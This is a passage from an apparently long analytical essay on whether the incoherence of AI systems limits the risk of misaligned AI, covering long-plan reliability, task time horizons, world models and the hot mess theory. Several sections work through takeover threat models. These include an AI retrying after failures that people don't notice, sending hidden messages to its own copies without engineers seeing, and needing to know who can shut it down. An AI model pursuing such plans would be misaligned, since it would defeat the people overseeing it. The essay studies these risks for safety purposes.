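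*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe* goes further. Its thesis is that an AI capable of years of difficult scientific work would already be goal-directed enough to cause a catastrophe if its goals were wrong. The authors have in mind work on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. In outline, they argue as follows:

1. People can describe the result they want from such a project, but nobody knows the steps in advance.
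2. The project will run into too many unfamiliar obstacles for anyone to prepare the AI for each of them. It has to work out for itself which actions will still lead to the result.
3. An AI that has overcome a hundred varied obstacles can probably overcome another of similar difficulty, including one that people put there on purpose, such as a security measure.
4. Training shapes behavior, and many different goals fit the same behavior. The AI will probably end up with a goal that its developers did not intend, and people who try to stop it will be one more obstacle.

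The paper states that the AI would not have to be superintelligent or "optimally goal-directed" in all situations. It compares the AI to humans, who have transformed the planet even though they often give up on things. According to the paper, an AI whose goals changed during a project would most likely break down, but if it stayed competent enough to finish the science, it could end up competently pursuing the wrong goal.

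They also consider whether developers could avoid the problem by giving the AI only short tasks. Their example is an assistant that does the equivalent of four hours of human work at a time and makes a researcher 30 times as productive. In a 12-hour day it would have to do 360 hours of human work, or 90 tasks, so the researcher would have eight minutes to check each result and assign the next task. If developers wiped the assistant's memory after each task, it would spend the next one catching up. If they let it remember, it could make plans that last much longer than four hours.

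This shows that useful research needs some kind of memory, but knowledge can pass from one session to the next without a motive. A new employee can use her predecessor's notes on protein chemistry without adopting his ambitions. But the notes could also contain a plan, and someone with eight minutes to read them might not notice it.

The argument is persuasive about execution coherence, since an AI that can run a research program for five years can keep to a plan for five years, but it is less persuasive about the motive. In a comment on the report, one reader objected that scientific research may be more like chess than like changing the world. A chess AI can reliably choose strong moves without doing anything to prevent people from turning it off, because its optimization stays within the game. In principle, developers could likewise select an AI's scientific output for its scientific value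 alone, regardless of its uses or effects, though they would have to design the evaluation carefully to avoid rewarding such effects by accident.

One of the report's authors agreed that the danger comes from AIs that try to affect the real world. He added that an AI that only wanted to run certain computations might also act in the world to get more computing power. He thinks the difficulty is keeping a system's optimization within a safe, narrow domain, which he expects to be extremely hard for an AI capable of science.

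Both sides can accept that chess programs are harmless. *Chess bots do not have goals* suggests that many people who worry about AI may believe even a chess program would become dangerous with enough optimization. A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about advanced AI, replied that they had never heard anyone express this belief.

The reply about bounded tasks therefore works for some kinds of science but not others. The report gives the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of large-scale science, but an AI could search for a proof without any model of its developers. The report's engineering examples are better. The designer of a fusion rocket has to test the steel, negotiate with its supplier and perhaps find a new supplier. To do this well, an AI has to predict how people will respond and choose its actions accordingly. The vaccine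 program is similar, since it depends on volunteers, regulators and money.

Even in such a program, the AI's goal might leave room for correction. Another commenter doubted that capable agents pursue a fixed outcome within fixed constraints. An agent's goals could refer to concepts that it keeps refining, partly from human feedback. An AI that wanted the vaccine developed in whatever way its developers would endorse could work steadily for five years and still stop when they told it to. Carlsmith thinks people can probably get a lot of useful intellectual work from AIs that don't meet all of his conditions, for instance because they don't look far ahead or don't care about consequences in the world.

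An AI that can keep to a plan with help might not be able to do so alone. In a research program, colleagues notice when the AI drops a task, remind it of the objective and restart it after a failure. An AI secretly trying to seize power would have to catch its own lapses, and the same colleagues would be looking for those lapses to stop it.

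## How much inconsistency can a long plan survive?

Sohl-Dickstein's rough formula multiplies an AI's total capability by the fraction it applies coherently to get its effective capability, so a less consistent AI can still be more effective than a more consistent one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, proposed a similar product of intelligence and coherence, which he called the "general competence factor". He thought the classic arguments about AI risk would still hold if this factor replaced intelligence in them. On this view, inconsistency makes people safer only if coherence falls faster than capability grows. For example, if an AI that applied 80 percent of its capability coherently became ten times as capable, it would become less effective only if that fraction fell below 8 percent.

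The product treats a lapse as wasted effort, which is reasonable when a lapse only causes delay. A bricklayer who daydreams for 70 percent of the day still finishes the wall eventually. But a climber without a rope can die from a single slip. A plan to gain power against opposition would probably involve both kinds of work. An AI could easily repeat a failed calculation, while one careless message to an engineer might end the whole effort.

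### Errors over many steps

Suppose a plan has 500 steps and the AI gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If its errors are independent and it can't repair any of them, its chance of completing the plan is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula, in which an AI with reliability *p* per step can complete a plan of up to ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with probability *s*. An AI with 99 percent reliability has even odds of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9 percent reliability has even odds of completing 693. The second AI can finish plans ten times as long, though the two would do almost equally well on a test of single steps.

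An AI can also become more reliable by checking its work. Suppose it makes three independent attempts at every step, each either right or wrong, and goes with the majority. A step then fails only if at least two attempts are wrong, which happens about 0.03 percent of the time, and the chance of completing all 500 steps rises to 86 percent.

| How the AI carries out each step | Chance of completing 500 steps |
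|---|---|
| One try, 99% reliable | 0.7% |
| One try, 99.9% reliable | 61% |
| Majority of three independent tries, each 99% reliable | 86% |
| Majority of five independent tries, each 99% reliable | 99.5% |
| Majority of three tries, with a fifth of the errors common to all three | 33% |
| Majority of three tries that always make the same errors | 0.7% |

The improvement depends on the tries failing at different steps. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may all misread the same instruction. If every copy shares a fifth of its errors with all the others, 0.2 percent of steps will go wrong however many copies vote, and the chance of completing the plan cannot exceed 37 percent.

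Errors at different steps can also depend on one another. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes AI agents that work out value-added tax in five subtasks, where a wrong classification at the start can distort the tax rate and exemptions that follow. If each subtask were right for 90 percent of invoices and errors were independent, 59 percent of invoices would be entirely correct. If all the errors fell on the same difficult invoices, 90 percent would be correct, and if no two errors fell on the same invoice, only 50 percent would be. Multiplying the reliability of the steps can therefore underestimate or overestimate an AI's overall reliability.

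Some steps allow no second try. The AI in the earlier vaccine example could analyze a blood sample three times and compare the results, but it couldn't take back a dose already given to a volunteer. Having copies of the AI vote beforehand would catch a miscalculated dose, but not a reaction that none of them could foresee. If ten of the 500 steps are irreversible gambles, each with a 90 percent chance of going well, the plan succeeds about 35 percent of the time even if the AI performs the other 490 perfectly.

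### How models behave in long chains of steps

So far we have assumed that the AI is as reliable at the last step as at the first. Sinha and colleagues tested whether this is true of real models. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any errors came from failing to carry out the instructions.

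Almost all the models were close to perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning. Larger models handled long conversations better but were no less prone to self-conditioning.

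Self-conditioning, in which one slip makes the next more likely, would be reassuring if it were permanent, because it would make long plans fail. But the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Removing old turns from the conversation also helped the models that don't reason first. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) points to another simple aid, a counter that the model writes down. It reports that this counter does not slip, although an implicit count of rounds did in someone else's experiment.

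Sinha and colleagues also gave models a whole list of words at once and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

Models can complete far fewer steps when the steps are harder. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event mechanically causes the next. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both far newer than GPT-5. On one set of tasks, Fable's scores dropped sharply at around five steps. The decline was more gradual for Astra, and for Fable when it used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. At 13 steps, their scores were about a fifth of what they were on short chains. Astra's scores fell least when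 it used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The number of steps in a plan is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty unless one also knows what the steps are and what tools the AI has.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that voting can prevent errors over a million steps under favorable conditions. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Leading models had been reliable only up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a version of the puzzle that gives the model an explicit rule for choosing each move, and found that the model's failures fit a build-up of small random errors better than a breakdown in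 reasoning.

Errors of that sort are the easiest to correct. Meyerson and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which requires 1,048,575 moves. They asked for each move separately, and each request contained the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, and it kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

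If the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and only one wrong answer competes with it, the right answer is first to lead by *k* votes with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>). At 99 percent reliability, requiring a lead of three votes would solve the whole puzzle 34 percent of the time, and requiring four would solve it 99 percent of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer plans need little extra checking per step.

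This worked because the errors were mostly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped only marginally in their addition task. One likely reason is that their model's earlier mistakes stayed in the conversation, while every request in the Hanoi experiment started afresh.

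Voting also fails when the model isn't reliable enough at individual steps. *LEAD* (2026) tried voting with OpenAI's o4-mini on Checkers Jumping, another puzzle with a fixed set of moves. Even with 32 votes at each step, the model's accuracy was limited by how reliably it could execute a move it had already chosen. If a model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

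Each request in the Hanoi experiment involved planning only one move. The execution coherence came from the program that recorded the position and passed it on. An AI that forgets between sessions and behaves somewhat erratically could therefore take part in a very long plan, if something outside the sessions keeps track of the plan.

In the experiment, the researchers provided both that structure and the strategy, and every move had one correct answer. In a seizure of power, people who resisted would respond to the AI's moves, so nobody could write them all out in advance. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from insight, by which they mean coming up with ideas and plans, and they leave insight mostly to future work. They also expect small steps to make AI safer, because people can audit each step and restrict what it can affect. An AI using this method secretly would have to hide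 a great deal of activity, since the puzzle took over three million responses at three or more votes per move.

### How long a task can an AI finish?

Most real projects don't divide into equal steps. The research organization METR instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An AI's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent.

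In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. If the older ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons still applied, a 16-hour horizon would shrink to roughly three or four hours at 80 percent. A run in which the AI loses track of the task counts as a failure, so these figures already include lapses, and multiplying them by a coherence fraction would count the same lapses twice.

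Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used METR's 170 tasks to offer a simple explanation of why an AI might manage an eight-hour task but not a 16-hour one. He suggested that an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by how long a human would take, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The 50 percent horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, is then a half-life. An AI with a half-life of 16 hours would complete a 32-hour task 25 percent of the time and a 64-hour task about 6 percent of the time. To reach 99 percent reliability, it would be limited to tasks of about 14 minutes.

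The constant-risk model fit METR's results reasonably well. It implied an 80 percent horizon about a third as long as the 50 percent horizon, and the measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a quarter. People did better on long tasks than the model would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks that took an hour and a half, which would imply a 6 percent success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though the difference could also come from combining people of different ability in one curve.

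Ord has since changed his mind about AI. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk of failure falls as a task continues. In Hamilton's formula, the chance of success is 0.5 raised to the power *r*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *r* is the length of the task divided by the 50 percent horizon and *k* describes how the risk changes. A *k* of 1 means constant risk, and a lower value means falling risk. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

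| Risk of failure | Task a tenth of the 50% horizon | Task at the 50% horizon | Task ten times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (*k* = 1) | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Falling, as estimated for AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| Falling, as estimated for people (*k* = 0.37) | 74% | 50% | 20% |

The choice of formula matters most for long plans. For a plan ten times as long as its horizon, an AI's chance of success is about one in 1,000 under constant risk and about one in 16 under Hamilton's estimate. The data are also poor for high success rates. Ord notes that the 99 percent horizon is a twentieth as long under Hamilton's formula as under METR's curve, and that nobody knows which is right.

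Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that these curves cannot show whether the risk falls during a task. Suppose some tasks are easy and others hard, and the risk is constant within each. Among long tasks, the AI fails nearly all the hard ones, so most of its successes are on easy ones. The combined curve then flattens as if the risk were falling during each task.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao used them to reanalyze METR's data and found no clear evidence that the risk declines over the course of a task. For the five most capable models in METR's older dataset, the results were evidence against such a decline. These conclusions depend on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, such as that runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. In the newer dataset, they also depend on how METR obtained the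 human times. They are still a good reason not to treat the one-in-16 figure as the odds for any particular plan.

METR's tasks also leave out much of what would make a plan to gain power difficult. A computer can score them automatically, and the AI doesn't have to deal with other agents. Simulated businesses are closer to such a plan. *Vending-Bench* (Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, 2025) tests agents' long-term coherence, and *CEO-Bench* (2026) puts agents in charge of a company for 500 simulated days. When its developers cut the period to 50 days, every model they tested still finished with less cash than it started with, so length alone doesn't explain the agents' poor results. Removing the company's competitor made the task significantly easier, which suggests that opposition can matter as much as length.

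### Trying again after a failure

All these figures describe a single attempt. An AI that fails may be able to try again, unless people notice and stop it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and after each failure people notice and end the effort with probability *d*. With unlimited attempts, the AI's overall chance of success is *s*/(*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*).

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | People notice 50% of failures | People notice 10% of failures | People notice 2% of failures |
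|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 34% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 72% |
| 30% | 46% | 81% | 96% |

An AI that fails 19 times out of 20 would still probably succeed eventually if people noticed only 2 percent of its failures. If they noticed half, its chance of eventually succeeding would fall to about one in ten. How much inconsistency a plan can survive therefore depends heavily on monitoring, which people can improve without changing the AI's coherence.

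Inconsistency can also make failures easier to notice. An erratic AI may leave a task half finished or tell its developers what it has done. Suppose an AI keeps trying until it succeeds or people notice a failure. If a steady AI succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts and people notice 2 percent of its failures, it has an 85 percent chance of succeeding before it is noticed. If lapses halve its success rate and people notice 10 percent of its failures, that chance drops to 34 percent.

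The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But an AI may learn from a failure that nobody noticed, and people may tighten security after one they did notice. METR's review of failed runs found that newer agents were markedly better at adapting to mistakes, while older ones tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. Better adaptation would raise the chance of success on later attempts.

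Repeating the same plan may achieve nothing, however. A 5 percent success rate could mean that every plan works one time in 20, or that one plan in 20 always works and the others never do. In the second case, an AI with a plan that never works will fail however often it tries. METR's data lie somewhere between these extremes. As Zhao reports, Nguyen and Fithian found that when METR ran an AI several times on the same task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent. A low success rate is therefore still somewhat reassuring even when an AI can try many times, though a plan that works once is likely to work again.

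A thousand copies of a misaligned AI can make a thousand attempts, but if they share a misunderstanding, they may all fail at the same point. People also get a thousand chances to notice a failure, and noticing one could be enough for developers to suspend every copy.

The UK AI Security Institute has tested AI agents on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The agents completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in 6 of 10 in later testing. If failures were independent and equally likely at each step, these results would imply success rates of 96.3 and 98.4 percent per step. Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate, since 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate of completing the attack between about 7 and 65 percent. The results still show that an AI can sometimes complete a long chain of dependent steps even if it fails in many of its runs.

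In a simulation, evaluators can restore the network after each failure and start a new run. A failure on a real network could alert its defenders, who might disconnect the agent, fix the weakness it had used and warn other organizations. The test also ends when the agent completes the last step, whereas an AI that had seized power would have to keep it while people tried to take it back.

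## How accurate and consistent must the AI's picture of the world be?

An AI can carry out every step of a plan perfectly and still fail because the steps were wrong. If it expects a guard to go home at six and he stays until seven, careful execution won't help. Whether the steps are right depends on the AI's world model, which can be inaccurate or contradict itself.

A tourist who navigates Boston with a map of Chicago has a consistent picture of the streets but gets lost at once. Another tourist has a Boston street atlas that shows a bridge open to cars on page 4 and closed on page 9. A contradiction always involves an error, so one of the pages must be wrong, but she can drive around for a week without noticing as long as she never needs the bridge.

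### Good directions from a bad map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that an AI can predict well with an inaccurate internal map. The researchers started from records of taxi rides in Manhattan and turned routes into lists of directions, such as "east, north, northeast". They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next turn. The networks never saw a map of the 4,580 intersections. One learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes calculated with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random routes.

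All three networks gave valid routes 96 to 99 percent of the time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 percent of the time.

The team then tested whether each network had one coherent map. If two taxis reach the same corner by different roads and have the same destination, a network with a single map should accept the same continuations for both. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the random-walk network's routes implied, adding a false street only when a route forced them to. The result had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers passing above other streets. Random errors don't explain this, because when the team added errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

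Finally, at every turn they had some chance of replacing the network's choice with a random legal turn, and the network had to find its way from there.

| Chance of a forced turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained with altered street lengths | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% valid | 96% valid | 99% valid |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
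| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*, Vafa says that closing 1 percent of the streets cut a network's navigation accuracy from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. The published test forced turns on the network and left the streets open, but the lesson is similar. The shortest routes used in training averaged about 40 turns, so a 1 percent chance of a forced turn at each one would affect roughly a third of routes. The network trained on these routes failed on about that share, which suggests that one forced turn was usually enough to ruin a route.

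### A good map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) conclude instead that the random-walk network had a faithful map and used it. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could tell from the network's internal activity, with at least 90 percent accuracy, that the taxi was there. They could also recover most of the streets between intersections. When they edited the activity so that the taxi's encoded position was next to its destination, the network usually chose the correct turn for that position.

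The network's mistakes came from losing track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping codes, and on long, meandering rides the signal for the true position weakens until the signal for a wrong one can exceed it. The network might then choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the real one. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

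A system with a sound map can therefore act as if the map were contradictory because it misjudges where it is on the map. But the original conclusion still holds for the network trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 percent of intersections in that network. It represented the direction of its destination only roughly and contained little else that resembled a street map, but this was enough for it to give near-perfect directions on ordinary trips.

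The difference seems to depend mainly on how varied the training data is. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that learned the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games failed immediately when the researchers forced unusual moves on it, while one trained on artificial games was nearly perfect. Experts rarely blunder, so their games leave out many of the positions that the rules allow. An AI that has practiced on a wide range of tasks, including many that went wrong, should have a more reliable picture of the world than one that has only seen things go well.

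In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions almost exactly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and the distance between them. But the best-fitting formula was different for each of five samples of solar systems, and several of the formulas left out distance.

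*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that such failures are not inherent in transformers. The earlier network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which coordinates were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to make their network robust to its own errors. The network then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also let it see only the last few positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces. That restriction was a hint, however, because they already knew that the force depends only on the present state, and nobody can give a similar hint about how a parliament would respond to a crisis.

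### Do newer models have a more unified picture?

Other training methods have also improved the taxi map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. This method scored 0.71 on the test of two taxis at the same corner, the highest of the methods compared.

It is harder to tell whether a general language model has one picture of the world, because nobody has a complete list of what should be in it. Researchers can still check whether the model's answers are consistent. Suppose a model gives an 80 percent probability that a news source is careful. It also gives a 90 percent probability that a particular report is true if the source is careful, and 40 percent if it isn't. Together, these answers imply that the report is true with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80 percent. If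 the model answers 60 percent when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent.

Potash (2026) asked seven recent models questions of this kind, each in a separate conversation, in *Latent Coherence*. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by less than two percentage points on average from what their other answers implied. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger contradictions, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Within every model, larger contradictions tended to go with larger errors, which is partly inevitable because two answers that disagree cannot both be right.

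However, the question contained all the necessary evidence, so these results don't show whether what a model learned in training is consistent. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) comes closer to testing that by asking for the same fact directly and in smaller steps. Larger models' answers to the two versions matched more often, but even among the most accurate models, agreement on one benchmark reached only 59.7 percent. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) speculates that the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems is a "local world model", which applies to some situations and not others.

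### Contradictory beliefs that never meet

Philosophers have described people similarly. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalled that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, but he never acted on all of them at once. His beliefs were in fragments, and he relied on different fragments in different situations. When he finally put them together, he concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

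The main evidence for this view in *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) is that people have information they can use for some purposes but not for others. For example, someone may type her front door code every evening but be unable to tell it to a guest.

Forcing a fragmented mind into consistency does not necessarily improve it. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, argues that it is generally better to draw on an inconsistent set of beliefs than to make the whole set consistent. For example, Lewis's only true belief of the three was that the street and the railroad were parallel. If he had restored consistency by dropping it, he would have been left with two consistent but false beliefs.

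A contradiction in an AI's beliefs therefore matters when its plan needs both sides of the contradiction. Lewis could walk along Nassau Street with no trouble from his beliefs about the railroad, but he would have gone wrong if he had set off from the street expecting to cross the tracks. Similarly, an AI might say in conversation that it has no internet access and then use that access competently in a programming task. This contradiction would not stop it from attacking a computer network. But if it knew during the task that engineers read its logs, and ignored this when it wrote a secret message to another copy of itself, the contradiction would expose the plan.

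### What each kind of harm has to get right

A takeover would draw on many parts of the AI's picture of the world. The AI would need to understand its own situation, including which computers it runs on, who can turn it off and what those people can see. It would need to predict how people would respond to what it does and to what they suspect. It would also need to know who controls money, electricity, weapons and the loyalty of officials, and what would make that control last. A severe accident or a narrow attack would require much less understanding.

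| Part of the picture | Takeover | Narrow attack | Severe accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's own situation | Accurate for as long as people could still stop it | Accurate enough to reach the target | Can be entirely wrong |
| How people would respond | Accurate over months or years, including responses to setbacks | Accurate until the damage is done | Can be entirely wrong |
| How power is held | Accurate for governments, companies and armed forces | Hardly needed | Not needed |
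| The technical means | Accurate for every essential step | Accurate for one weapon or system | Good enough for people to entrust the AI with the task |

Greater accuracy makes a takeover more likely to succeed but an accident less likely to happen, because accidents often result from false beliefs. The worst case is an AI accurate enough to pass every test but wrong about something nobody tested. A company that tested the shortest-route taxi network only on ordinary trips would have measured 99 percent accuracy and deployed it.

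An attacker can succeed even if most of its beliefs about the world are false. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had delusions about the end of the world, but it knew enough chemistry to make nerve gas. An AI that planned to disable a power grid could be wrong about politics, history and its own origins and still succeed if it understood the grid's control software.

Brittleness is more reassuring in the case of a takeover, because people who resist an AI create detours deliberately and look for the ones it handles worst. Even the random-walk network, which had the good map, did worse when detours were chosen this way. When Vafa and colleagues forced three-quarters of its turns, it completed 74 percent of routes if the forced turns were random, but only 51 percent if each was the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

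The taxi networks, however, could not see the results of their moves, while an AI agent can look at what happened and correct its picture. A wrong guess about a program matters little, because the agent can run the program, read the error message and try again. Experimenting on people in this way is much harder. An AI could not test how a government would respond to losing its data centers without taking them, or at least alarming someone.

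Planning everything in advance would not fully solve this. *From Word to World* (2025) used language models to simulate text-based environments and checked whether plans that worked in the simulation also worked in the real environment. In three highly structured environments, one model's plans carried over at rates between 91 and 96 percent. In an online shop, where searches can return almost anything, the rate was typically below 80 percent. A society trying to stop an AI is far less predictable than a shop, so the AI's plans would probably carry over even less often.

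Some AIs also have a poor grasp of their own situation. An AI would need to understand its situation even to consider a takeover, as Carlsmith requires. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked a model 20 times who it was. The model was a version of GPT-4.1 that researchers had made misaligned by training it to write insecure code. Its answers fell into five incompatible identities, whereas the original GPT-4.1 described itself the same way every time. Models that companies release took a single position in all 20 answers on 71 to 94 percent of 175 questions. Graham and colleagues stress that this does not prove those models coherent, because their method is designed to catch only glaring contradictions. Still, the results mean that confusion in deliberately misaligned laboratory models is poor evidence that misaligned AIs in general would be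 confused about themselves.

### False beliefs in power

False beliefs contributed to millions of deaths in the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's 1958 campaign to transform China's farming economy. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths in the countryside. The estimates collected in the encyclopedia article *Great Leap Forward* run from 15 to 55 million.

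Local officials feared political persecution and competed to meet quotas based on Mao's exaggerated claims. Officials at each level inflated the harvest figures they passed upwards. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the government reported 375 million tons of grain in one year when the country had produced only about 200 million. Some villages that reported a bountiful harvest had already eaten the seed for the next one. The state as a whole was in a position like Lewis's, with the truth in the villages and a contradictory figure in the capital, and it distributed food according to the capital's figure.

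The government acted on its belief that food was abundant. Collectors took grain as "surplus" when there was no surplus. The political scientist Yang Dali, whose account appears in doc.surf's *great chinese famine*, links this "illusion of superabundance" to the decision to move millions of peasants from farming to making iron and steel, much of which was too weak to sell. China also roughly doubled its grain exports between 1957 and 1959.

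False beliefs were only part of the cause. Errors in the harvest forecast became deadly because nothing in the procurement system corrected them in time. Meng and colleagues calculate that villages kept enough food on average to avoid a severe famine, and they blame the system for failing to adjust to the actual harvest and for taking a larger share from more productive regions. Suppose two regions each need 60 tons to live on. The state expects one to harvest 100 tons and plans to take 40, and expects the other to harvest 70 and plans to take 10. If both harvests are a fifth smaller than expected and the state still takes the planned amounts, the richer region is left with 40 tons and the poorer one with 46. This fits their finding that more people died where the land produced more food per person.

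An AI that distributed a country's food using false stock figures could cause a similar disaster without any ambition or lasting goal. But the famine is weak evidence that an AI could gain power with false beliefs. The Communist Party had governed China since 1949, and although it was wrong about harvests, it was right that officials would obey. They obeyed out of fear, and the same fear made them lie about the grain. A rebel army that thought it had almost twice as much food as it did would soon have to retreat, and its enemies would take advantage of the mistake. The Party made an error of that size and stayed in power because no one in the country was strong enough to remove it.

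## Do AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable?

The lapses and contradictions of today's models are reassuring in the long run only if more capable models will have them too. In a 2023 essay, Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more capable models will have more of them. He called this the hot mess theory and meant it to apply to any intelligent agent, not only to AI.

### A survey of 60 entities

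Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory by surveying acquaintances with research backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models. Two separate groups then ranked all 60, one by intelligence and the other by coherence. He did not tell the raters his hypothesis, and he shuffled the starting order for each of them.

Entities that raters ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The pattern appeared separately among living creatures, organizations and AI models. The raters also judged AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

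Eleven raters from similar backgrounds are a small sample, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. The coherence raters also disagreed so widely that it is unclear what their average ranking measures. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that the result could be an illusion, since a crow may look less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand fewer of its actions.

A low ranking for coherence may also be weak evidence of safety. One reader pointed out that the US Congress was among the least coherent organizations in the survey. If Congress could achieve almost anything it wanted, it would presumably still gather resources and remove obstacles.

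### Steady errors and scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with measurements. They asked how much of a model's error is the same in every run and how much changes from run to run, using a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, with each summed over all the questions in a test. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same errors every time, to 1, where all its error comes from variance.

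Suppose a model answers a four-option question ten times, choosing the correct option, A, twice and B eight times. Each answer becomes a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and the answer's error is its squared distance from the correct list. A right answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one 1² + 1², or 2, so the model's average error is 1.6. Its average answer is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so the squared bias is (1 − 0.2)² + (0 − 0.8)², or 1.28. The remaining 0.32 is variance, and error-incoherence is 0.32/1.6, or 0.2.

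| Ten answers (A is correct) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
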